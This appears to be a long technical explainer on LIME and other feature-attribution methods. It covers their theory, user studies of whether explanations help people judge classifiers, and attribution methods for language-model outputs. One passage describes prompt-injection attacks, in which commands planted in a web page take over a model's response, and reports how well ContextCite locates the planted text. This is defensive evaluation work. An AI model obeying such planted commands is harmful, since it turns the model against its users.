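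In an image comparison in *Playing the network backward* (2026), LIME was also much better than the plain gradient at locating objects but no better at predicting the network's response. With 1,000 samples and 80 superpixels, LIME scored 0.93 on the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-ranked point lies on the labelled object. The gradient scored 0.56. In a test that changed pixels in order of importance, LIME scored 6.37 and the gradient 6.33, where lower is better, but the difference is within the margin of error. This test is somewhat unfair to LIME, which gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score and so doesn't rank the pixels within it.

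### Disagreement between methods

When the correct explanation is unknown, a user might run several methods and trust what they agree on. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often the methods agree. They applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods to the same predictions, using enough samples that random variation should have little effect.

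For a neural classifier of news texts, one study compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words held the same rank in both lists. LIME agreed with the other methods more than KernelSHAP did. Its ranking of all the words had a correlation of 0.4 to 0.6 with theirs, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP's. But in *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), which explained a model that summarises news articles, LIME had the lowest overlap with the other methods.

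Krishna and colleagues found that LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95% of their top superpixels on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The superpixels were ready-made outlines of whole objects, and a photograph usually has only a few of these, which makes agreement easier. Both methods also query the network on the same kind of altered image, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, as with LIME and integrated gradients.

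Disagreement between methods doesn't prove that one is wrong. A gradient and a LIME coefficient can differ and both be correct, because they measure different changes.

### What attributions cannot determine

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some widely used methods can be no better than guessing at questions about a model's behaviour near an input. One such question is whether a higher income would raise a loan applicant's chance of approval. The theorems apply to methods with two properties:

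- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the reference inputs.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. The proof relies on completeness tying the attribution to the model's output at the reference, a point that may be far from the input. Suppose two loan models use only income, the applicant earns 50,000, and the reference is an income of zero.

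| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 40,000 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 50,000 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 60,000 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Any complete method gives income an attribution of 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 in both models. But a raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any two behaviours near the input, there are models that behave in these two ways and have the same attribution. The result requires a class of models flexible enough to include such pairs, such as neural networks. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that the attributions are useless for a typical model.

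The theorems do not cover LIME. Bilodeau and colleagues list it among the methods that lack the two properties, and its coefficients generally don't add up to a fixed total. The theorems also assume features that can take many values, such as income, whereas a word in LIME's presence vector is only on or off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* overstates the result by summarising it as a limit on every attribution method.

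LIME has a similar weakness, however. If it weights all perturbed samples equally, it gives the same coefficients for a spam filter that flags messages containing both "free" and "prize" as for one that flags messages containing either word. Yet removing one of the words from a message that contains both changes only the first filter's output.

In experiments on five tabular data sets, Shapley values and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case, while LIME and two gradient-based methods sometimes did much better. On three image data sets, every method performed about as well as guessing. But the version of LIME in these tests added random noise to individual pixels and used only 100 samples. Each handwritten digit in one of the data sets has 784 pixels, so LIME had to fit far more coefficients than it had samples. The image results are therefore little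 evidence of how well LIME works with superpixels.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two correlated features have opposite orders of importance in two equally good models, a single ranking of the pair can't be faithful to both. This doesn't rule out a faithful explanation of one fixed classifier. If a developer retrains the classifier and the top two words in LIME's explanation swap places, both explanations may be correct.

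### Testing a narrower question directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then querying the model about it. They prove that this works for testing whether a model responds to small changes in certain features, if there is a known limit on how fast its output can change. In their example, a watermark of ten pixels, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect, with over 90% probability and no false alarms, a model whose output changes by more than 1% when the pixel values change by up to 5%. A single pixel would need only five queries by their formula. The number grows exponentially with the number of features, so the approach is practical only for narrow questions.

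Testing the effect of removing parts of an input often takes much less computation. Querying the model once on an email without its header shows whether the prediction depends on the header, and if an input has only a few parts, the user can test every combination. The results still depend on what replaces the removed parts, but they involve no surrogate model or sampling error.

Direct queries require the user to know which words to test. Someone who has never thought of email headers wouldn't test "Posting", and a text with 60 distinct words has too many combinations of words to try. LIME can suggest words, and a direct query can then measure their effect.

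## Whether the explanations help people judge a model

LIME explains one prediction at a time, but someone deciding whether to use a classifier has to judge the whole model. Reading an explanation for every input would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a way to choose a few. They also tested whether explanations help real people judge a model, since people may miss things that a simulated user always notices. Later studies used stricter designs and got more mixed results.

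### Choosing a few explanations to represent a model

The selection method, submodular pick, starts by running LIME on every input in a collection. It puts the results in an explanation matrix W, with a row for each input and a column for each word. The entry W_ij is the absolute value of word j's coefficient in the explanation of input i, or zero if that explanation doesn't include the word. The importance of word j is the square root of its column total:

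I_j = √(W_1j + W_2j + … + W_nj)

A word that appears in many explanations has high importance, but importance grows with the square root of the word's total weight, so four times the weight only doubles the importance.

Submodular pick looks for the B explanations with the highest coverage, where B is the number the user is willing to read. The coverage of a set of explanations is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of them. Each word counts once, so a second explanation with the same words adds nothing.

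In this made-up matrix, LIME has explained four newsgroup posts using two words each.

| | Host | Posting | God | church | Coverage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Post 2 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Post 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.8 |
| Post 4 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Column total | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 | |
| Importance | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

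Finding the best set is NP-hard, so the algorithm works greedily, adding at each step the explanation that increases coverage most. With a budget of two, it starts with Post 1, which ties with Post 4 for the highest coverage. Post 2 would then add 0.4, Post 3 would add 0.3 and Post 4 would add nothing, so the algorithm picks Post 2 and reaches a coverage of 1.5. The best pair, however, is Posts 2 and 3, which cover all four words and reach a coverage of 1.8.

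The greedy choice always reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible coverage, or about 63%, because coverage is submodular, which means that an explanation adds no more to a set than to any subset of it. Adding all B explanations from the best set would close the remaining gap to the best coverage, so at least one of them must close at least 1/B of it, and the greedy step does at least as well. After B steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/B)^B of the best coverage, a fraction that never exceeds 1/e. With a budget of two, the gap is at most a quarter, so the greedy choice is guaranteed to reach at least 75% of the best coverage, and it reaches 83% in the example.

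High coverage doesn't guarantee that the chosen explanations are useful. Posts 1 and 4 tie even though Post 1 has larger coefficients, because coverage only records whether a word appears. A flaw that affects few predictions will usually have low importance, so submodular pick may leave it out. The method also has to explain every input before choosing any, which would take 50 minutes for 1,000 posts at three seconds each. Ribeiro and colleagues gave no version for images, because a superpixel in one photograph has no counterpart in another.

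### The 2016 experiments

#### Choosing the better classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues compared their newsgroup classifier, which relied on words from email headers, with a second version. Before training the second one, they manually removed many of the words that would be no use outside the newsgroups.

| Training data | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
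| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who relied on held-out accuracy would choose the worse classifier. The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Participants saw six posts, with a six-word explanation from each classifier side by side, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Each of the four conditions had 100 people and paired a source of explanations (LIME or the greedy word-removal method) with a way of choosing posts (submodular pick or a random draw).

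Participants were good at identifying the better classifier in all four conditions. They did better with LIME than with greedy explanations, and much better with posts chosen by submodular pick than with posts chosen at random. But no group made the choice without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations added. Since the greedy explanations also worked well, much of the benefit may have come from seeing words like "Posting", whatever their coefficients.

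#### Removing misleading words

In the next experiment, crowd workers tried to repair the worse classifier. Each person saw ten explanations, each made up of ten words, and marked the words that the classifier shouldn't use. They never saw the web pages that the researchers used to measure the result.

Ten people worked on the original classifier. For each person, the researchers retrained it without the words that person had marked, which produced ten new classifiers. Five people then worked on each of these, producing 50, and a third round produced 250. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier took three rounds and just under 11 minutes of work.

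Accuracy on the web pages improved, more with submodular pick than with random posts. People removed an average of 200 words over the three rounds with submodular pick, compared with 157 with random posts. At least half of the people selected 174 of those 200 words, and all of them selected 68.

This is better evidence than an opinion about trust, because the researchers measured accuracy on new data. However, the 250 final classifiers are not independent, because each set of 25 shares the deletions of one of the ten original participants. Also, no group chose from a plain list of common words in the posts, which might have exposed "Posting" and "Host" just as well.

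#### Husky or wolf

For the third experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished huskies from wolves. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

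| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but we can't tell how much of it came from the explanations and how much from looking again. The same students answered the same questions twice, and no control group took a second look without explanations. The flaw was also easy to identify, since 12 students had suspected the snow before seeing any explanation. The experiment included no good classifier, so it can't show whether explanations make people distrust bad classifiers in particular or classifiers in general.

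### Predicting what a model will do

A person who understands a classifier should be able to predict its output on new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used this idea to test LIME and four other methods with 32 undergraduates who had some training in computer science or statistics. The study used two classifiers, one that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year and one that labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

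They ran two kinds of test:

- In forward simulation, participants studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated their predictions.
- In counterfactual simulation, participants saw an input, the classifier's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

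In both, the classifier was right on half of the original inputs, so participants couldn't succeed by always giving the true answer.

With the census data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from an average of 70.7%, with a margin of error of 8.8 points. With the film reviews, it raised accuracy by only 1.0 point from 62.7%, but the margin of error was 9.6 points, so a moderate benefit can't be ruled out. The census result is also less certain than it looks, because it was the only significant one among ten combinations of method and data. Even if no method had any effect, ten independent tests would have about a 13% chance of producing at least one result this strong.

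Participants always predicted without explanations first, so practice may have improved their later predictions. Practice probably doesn't account for the whole gain with LIME, since accuracy on the census data rose by only 0.3 to 5.3 points with the other four methods.

One of the film-review failures shows a limit of LIME's coefficients. The classifier rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. In the edited version, "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid", and the prediction changed to negative. LIME's explanation of the original had an intercept of 0.91 and five words with coefficients below 0.04, so it gave readers no reason to expect the edits to change the prediction. Hase and Bansal conclude that LIME failed to identify the words necessary for the prediction. But LIME describes the effect of removing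 words from the original sentence, so even a perfect explanation couldn't include the effect of adding "devoid".

Participants rated LIME's explanations highest for both types of data, but their ratings didn't predict whether they answered correctly. This weakens evidence from studies that only ask people how helpful an explanation is, such as the one that collected ratings of GLIME.

People may also fail to use information that the explanations contain. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained a computer model to do a version of the census task. After 16 examples, it was right 94.2% of the time with LIME's explanations and 82.3% without them. Human participants were right 81.9% of the time with the explanations and 70.7% without them. The comparison is slightly unfair because the computer model also saw the explanation of each input it had to judge, and the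 coefficients and intercept together can reveal the output.

#### The husky experiment with a control group

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the husky task with a stronger design. Different people saw different explanations, one group saw none, and a control group saw maps of visually striking regions unrelated to the classifier. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output on seven new ones without explanations. The researchers recruited 1,150 people online for this and two other tasks, and each group had about 30 people after screening.

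The other tasks involved two plant families whose leaves can't be told apart by shape and two species of fox that a standard image network often confuses. The table gives the accuracy of participants' predictions in the final session for three of the six explanation methods. LIME was not among the six, and the closest method to it is occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures the change in output.

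| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Unrelated map | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |

The husky result answers the main objection to the 2016 experiment, at least for similar methods. People who saw real explanations learned to predict the biased classifier much better than people who saw none, and the unrelated maps didn't help. The benefit was smaller on the leaves, and no method gave a significant improvement on the foxes.

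Colin and colleagues think this is because the methods show which part of an image a network uses but not which property of that part. A reader can guess the rule if the explanation highlights snow, but if it highlights a fox's ear, the network may be using the ear's shape, length or colour. In support of this, explanations helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, though three tasks are too few to establish the pattern. LIME has the same limitation, since a superpixel's coefficient doesn't identify which property of the superpixel mattered.

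They also found that deletion scores didn't predict which methods helped people. If anything, methods with better scores were slightly less useful. So an explanation that does well on the faithfulness tests may not help its reader.

#### When the explanation is correct but the reader isn't

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the quality of an explanation from the reader's ability to use it. They drew artificial curves and simulated a classifier whose decisions depended on a known part of each curve. Each of 200 participants saw highlights that overlapped this part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice trials with feedback, they predicted the classifier's decisions on 20 new curves. The highlights looked like those of methods similar to LIME, but the study did not test LIME itself.

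Participants were less accurate at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants did much better than chance. Some of those who predicted well gave the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier had used. A more faithful explanation can therefore help, but some readers won't find the rule even when the explanation highlights it exactly.

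Readers can also draw conclusions that the numbers don't support. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), four participants read the sign and size of a feature's contribution as showing which way to change the feature. LIME's explanations of tables can lead to the same mistake. A negative coefficient for "age 30 to 40" means being in this range lowers the output compared with being outside it. It doesn't show whether the output would rise for someone older, someone younger, or both.

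### Finding a flaw that nobody has pointed out

In the husky experiment, two visible mistakes hinted at the flaw, but developers often have no such hint. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how well explanations work when the user doesn't know what to look for.

Researchers trained image networks to rely on one of three artificial cues: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants knew which kinds of flaw were possible and others didn't. Each participant saw one of three types of explanation, or only the predictions. The explanations were SmoothGrad, which highlights parts of the image; TCAV, which measures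 the influence of concepts that the user defines in advance; and a list of the most influential training images. The researchers didn't test LIME.

The table gives the median recommendation for a flawed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation | Not told about possible flaws | Told about possible flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
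| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the flaw is unknown. The explanations lowered the median score by one point to 3, the middle of the scale, which suggests that participants became doubtful but did not reject the classifier. Only those who knew about the possible flaws and used TCAV moved further towards rejecting it.

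The researchers' measurements on the networks help explain this. The highlighting methods usually found a visible tag. But on images without the tag, the explanations of a flawed network gave no clear sign of the flaw. LIME must have the same problem, because it can't give a coefficient to a tag that isn't there. If a cue is rare, even a careful selection of explanations may not include it. The highlighting methods also did poorly on background blur. LIME would have no separate part of the image to represent the blur, as with the sepia photograph.

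The highlighting methods tended to mark the tag even when the network didn't use it. LIME is probably less prone to this error because it covers the tag and checks whether the output changes. But a grey patch can itself change the output, so LIME can still make the error.

#### Experts who trust the charts

Experience with machine learning doesn't solve the problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a census data set and a model trained on it. Some used SHAP, a software package that estimates Shapley values, and others used a type of model simple enough to plot directly. The researchers left out LIME because it explains only individual predictions.

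The researchers built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38, which made the model predict unusually high incomes at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed, and one of the others accepted the spike as reasonable because the chart showed it so clearly. Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

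Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts altered to show the least important features as the most important. These participants were less confident in the model but no less willing to use it. Across all groups, about two-thirds considered the model ready for use. Some participants trusted the tools because the tools were popular and publicly available, a reason that would apply equally to LIME.

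### Making decisions with a model's help

Many users of explanations are using a classifier's advice to make a decision, such as whether a payment is fraudulent, not evaluating the classifier itself. An explanation might help them notice when the advice is wrong.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues, including Ribeiro, tested whether LIME's explanations help people judge a model in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). Crowd workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, with advice from a neural classifier that was right on 84% of them. One group saw the classifier's prediction and confidence. Other groups also saw highlights on the words that LIME identified as supporting the prediction. Each group had about 100 people, who received feedback after every review and a bonus for accuracy.

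On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they also saw the classifier's prediction and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, which was better than either people or the classifier alone. Adding LIME's highlights gave 88%, which was not a significant difference, and the highlights had no significant benefit on the book reviews either.

The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews, highlights made people more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they followed its advice more often in both cases. But on the book reviews, highlights helped when the classifier was wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that its mistakes were obvious enough to make people wary. They also tried highlighting evidence for both classes when the classifier was unsure. This made people less likely to follow its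 advice in those cases but didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

LIME's highlights may be faithful and still mislead readers in this task. If a classifier wrongly labels a mixed review positive, the review probably contains positive words, and LIME will highlight them, so the reader sees real evidence for the wrong answer.

#### Professional fraud analysts

Two studies tested LIME with people doing their normal jobs. In one, Jesus and colleagues' *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), three professional analysts reviewed online purchases for fraud. They were faster but much less accurate with only the classifier's score than with only the transaction details. Adding explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy.

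Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the study with the same analysts and got a different result. The earlier study used a sample in which half the purchases were fraudulent, although the true share among purchases sent for review was 15%. It also counted every mistake equally. The new study used the true share, let analysts refer difficult cases to a senior colleague, and measured how much of the possible revenue their mistakes would cost. It also included placebo explanations, some made of randomly chosen features and others of irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. Each condition had 500 transactions.

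| Information shown | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% |
| With the classifier's score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% |

LIME did not significantly change revenue or accuracy compared with the score alone, and it did no better than random features. As a group, LIME and the two other real methods made the analysts slower. The analysts were sure of their decision 36% of the time with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone. Placebos didn't raise their confidence in this way, so the analysts could tell a sensible explanation from a poor one, but this made no difference to their decisions.

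The study had only three analysts, so it can't show how other people would respond. The conditions also came in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the times. Even so, the outcome changed when the same analysts worked with a realistic share of fraud, which is a good reason to doubt the earlier, positive result.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a similar limit with a different kind of explanation. People judged tutors' responses to students with the help of an AI system. Written reasons and highlights improved their accuracy modestly, but in most conditions people were still less accurate than the AI system alone.

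### Why the results differ

The table compares the main results. For the studies that measured accuracy, the effect is the change compared with seeing no explanation.

| Study | Tested LIME? | Task | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, huskies | Yes | Identify what a classifier uses | 13 more of 27 students mentioned snow |
| Colin and colleagues, huskies | No | Predict its outputs | 15 to 21 points for the best three methods |
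| Hase and Bansal, census data | Yes | Predict its outputs | 11 points |
| Hase and Bansal, film reviews | Yes | Predict its outputs | 1 point, not significant |
| Colin and colleagues, foxes | No | Predict its outputs | Not significant |
| Adebayo and colleagues, unknown flaw | No | Decide whether to recommend it | Median fell from 4 to 3 out of 5 |
| Bansal and colleagues, beer reviews | Yes | Classify reviews with its advice | −1 point, not significant |
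| Amarasinghe and colleagues | Yes | Detect fraud with its advice | Not significant |

LIME succeeds most clearly on questions about the classifier itself, such as what it uses to recognise wolves. When the question is about the world, such as whether a payment is fraudulent, a list of the features behind the classifier's score doesn't show whether the score is right. The list helps only if the user can see that those features are bad reasons. Almost anyone can see that snow is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf, or that "Posting" is a bad reason to call a text atheist, but a fraud analyst who sees a plausible list of features has no such reason to object.

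The kind of data probably matters too. Every record in the census data has the same columns, so what a person learns about one record can apply to the next. Film reviews share few important words, and a coefficient for "bittersweet" helps little with a review that doesn't contain it. This may be why LIME's explanations clearly helped students predict the census classifier's output but not the film-review classifier's, although different students took the two tests.

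Participants also succeeded more often when the cue was visible in the examples they saw. A developer who suspects a particular cue can choose inputs that contain it and explain them for the class it would favour. Adebayo and colleagues recommend this for highlighting methods. A developer without a suspicion will find the cue only if it appears in the chosen explanations and they recognise it there. None of these studies has tested LIME with a control group on a flaw that participants had no reason to suspect, although finding such flaws is one of the main reasons to use LIME.

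## The same regression applied to generated text

A language model that answers a question about a news article returns text instead of a probability for each class. LIME's regression requires one number for each perturbed sample, so applying it to generated text means first choosing what number to record. Users also want to know something different, usually which sentences of a long source text led to the answer.

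*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts LIME's regression to find which sources cause a model to write a statement. These can differ from the sources that support the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, no sentence supports the statement, but the misread sentence caused it.

### How ContextCite works

1. Split the context, which is the text supplied along with the question, into sentences.
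2. Draw N presence vectors that keep each sentence with probability 1/2, and delete the other sentences. The question stays intact.
3. For each shortened context, compute the probability that the model would write its original response.
4. Convert each probability p to its logit, log(p / (1 − p)).
5. Fit a linear model to the logits with Lasso, and use its coefficients as the sentences' scores.

In step 3, the model computes the probability of the existing response instead of writing a new one. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. To explain one statement, ContextCite multiplies only the probabilities of that statement's tokens, given the question and the response so far. The same N runs can explain every statement in the response.

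The logit suits a linear model for two reasons. The logit and a linear model's output can both be any number, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. The logit also turns multiplication of the odds, p / (1 − p), into addition. In a made-up example, each of two sentences multiplies the odds of the response by 20.

| Sentences kept | Odds | Probability | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 0.99 | 4.6 |
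| One | 5 | 0.83 | 1.6 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.20 | −1.4 |

Removing the first sentence lowers the probability by 0.16, and removing the second lowers it by another 0.63. Each removal lowers the logit by 3.0, so a linear model fits the logits exactly. But the coefficients are no longer in percentage points, and the logit exaggerates differences between very unlikely responses. A fall from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ lowers the logit by 23, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.01 lowers it by only 9.

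Like LIME, ContextCite deletes parts of the input at random, queries the model and fits a sparse linear surrogate. It drops the proximity weight, so a context missing one sentence counts as much as a context missing ninety. The Lasso penalty, rather than a preset limit K, determines how many sentences get a nonzero score, and ContextCite doesn't refit the surrogate on those sentences afterwards. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the result as roughly LIME with a uniform kernel. Apart from the shrinkage that Lasso causes, the scores estimate Banzhaf values, as LIME's image coefficients do with a very wide kernel, so they mostly reflect each sentence's effect when about half of the context is missing.

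The regression's weights are a good guide to the full context only if removing a sentence from it has about the same effect as removing that sentence from the shortened contexts used to fit them. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. The logits formed four clusters, depending on which of two sentences remained, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

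### Why 32 removals can be enough

The surrogate in the Antarctica example used only 32 perturbed samples. Ordinary least squares can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 samples, but Lasso can come close if nearly all the coefficients are zero. In theory, the number of samples needed is proportional to k · log(d), where d is the number of sentences and k is the number that matter. If k stays the same, a context of 1,000 sentences needs only 1.5 times as many samples as a context of 100.

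To check that k is small, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed sentences one at a time from the contexts of 1,000 summarisation examples and 1,000 question-answering examples. They counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a generated statement by a factor of two or more. Few sentences were relevant, even in long contexts. However, this test misses repeated information, because removing one copy leaves another in place, just as changing either value in "1 OR 1" leaves the result at 1. The researchers acknowledge that a linear surrogate may also fail when many sentences contain the same information.

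The main tests of ContextCite used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, small open models from 2024, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three tasks. One measure was how much a statement's log-probability fell when the highest-scoring context sentences were removed. The other was how well the scores predicted the ranking of random removals by their effect. With 32 samples, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, average attention and semantic similarity, and using up to 256 samples improved it further. It predicted the effects of removals less well when the parts were single words instead of sentences, perhaps because a statement depends on more words than sentences and the words depend more on each other.

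Both measures delete sentences, so they favour ContextCite just as deletion tests favour LIME. Hidden instructions provide a more independent test because the cause of the response is known. In these attacks, someone plants a command in a web page to take over the response of any model that reads it. ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini, 85% of 22 computer-optimised attacks on the same model, and 90 of 91 attacks on Llama-3-8B. In one of the misses, Phi-3-mini had refused to summarise an article about a town, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. That may have been correct, because the model refused to discuss the sentence even without the attack.

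Deleting sentences can also mislead. If a text introduces John, then Charlie, and then refers to "he", deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. ContextCite can also miss the source of a statement that builds on an earlier part of the response. If a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, the second statement may get no source, because the first stays in place while ContextCite removes sentences from the context. A sentence that states a fact can also get a low score if the model had already learned that fact in training. That score is correct, but it may surprise a user who expects a citation.

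### Learning to attribute from attention

ContextCite needs at least 32 extra runs of the model for every response it explains. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that avoids these runs by learning from many examples in advance. AT2 uses attention weights, which determine how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights. In the ContextCite tests, averaging the weights over all heads worked nearly as well as the regression for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini.

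AT2 learns how much to rely on each head. The score of part i is

score(i) = Σ θ_h · a_h(i)

where a_h(i) is the attention that head h gives to part i while the model writes the response, and θ_h is the learned coefficient of that head. To find the coefficients, AT2 makes 32 random removals for each of 2,000 training examples and adjusts θ until the scores predict the effects of the removals. It then uses the same θ for every new prompt to that model.

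Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, with 400 examples from each data set. AT2 was about as accurate as a separate regression with many removals for each example. It worked about as well after training on general examples as after training on the task itself. Each explanation took less than half as long as one run of the model, whereas the regression takes 32 runs or more. Training takes about 64,000 runs, so AT2 saves computation only after about 2,000 explanations.

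AT2 needs the model's attention weights, so it isn't model-agnostic. Checking its scores also requires extra runs, because it produces no perturbed samples for a new prompt. With ContextCite, a user can hold back a few perturbed samples and check whether the surrogate predicts them.

### Models that return only text

ContextCite needs probabilities, which many commercial models do not return with their text. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduced MExGen, a framework that can work without them. MExGen has the model write a new response to each perturbed prompt and records how similar that response is to the original, for example with BERTScore, which compares texts using word embeddings. To limit the number of parts in a long prompt, MExGen first scores whole sentences and then divides only the most important ones into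 phrases or words.

The C-LIME version of the regression includes a proximity weight and switches off only a few parts of the prompt at a time. It therefore explains how the model responds to nearly complete prompts, while ContextCite explains the model's response to prompts with about half their parts removed. The number of samples is a small multiple of the number of parts, such as ten times.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed up to 20% of the tokens, most important first, and measured how much the response changed. In all five combinations of model and data set, C-LIME found more influential tokens than the SHAP package's default method for text. The margin was large for a small summarisation model (14.7 against 10.7, where higher is better) but slight for a larger one (31.7 against 30.7). Leave-one-out was also close to C-LIME in some cases, scoring 59.9 against 61.2 on question answering.

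The choice of similarity measure affects the ranking of the parts. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, more people thought the explanations were faithful when they were based on BERTScore than when they were based on the model's own probabilities. The automated tests didn't show this advantage, and participants could judge only how faithful an explanation looked.

### Where adding up separate effects falls short

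In "Her acting never fails to impress", neither "never" nor "fails" is praise, but together they are. An additive surrogate gives both words positive coefficients and can't show that they work as a pair. SPEX, which Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) describe in *SPEX*, adds terms for combinations of parts:

f(z) = Σ F(S) · (−1)^(number of parts of S that are on)

The sum runs over sets of parts S, and F(S) is the size of the term for each set. If only the empty set and single parts have non-zero terms, the sum is an ordinary linear model. A prompt with 128 sentences has 8,128 pairs and 341,376 triples, too many to test one by one. SPEX assumes that only a few terms are large. It chooses its perturbed samples with an error-correcting code, a tool for recovering messages from noisy signals, so that it can identify those terms without trying every set.

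The clearest evidence against a purely additive surrogate comes from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one article. Kang and colleagues explained the answers of Llama-3.2-3B, another small model from 2024. For contexts of 8 to 15 sentences, the surrogates had the following average R² on random removals.

| Surrogate | R² |
|---|---|
| LIME | 0.38 |
| With pairs | 0.63 |
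| With sets of up to three | 0.77 |
| With sets of up to four | 0.84 |
| SPEX | 0.87 |

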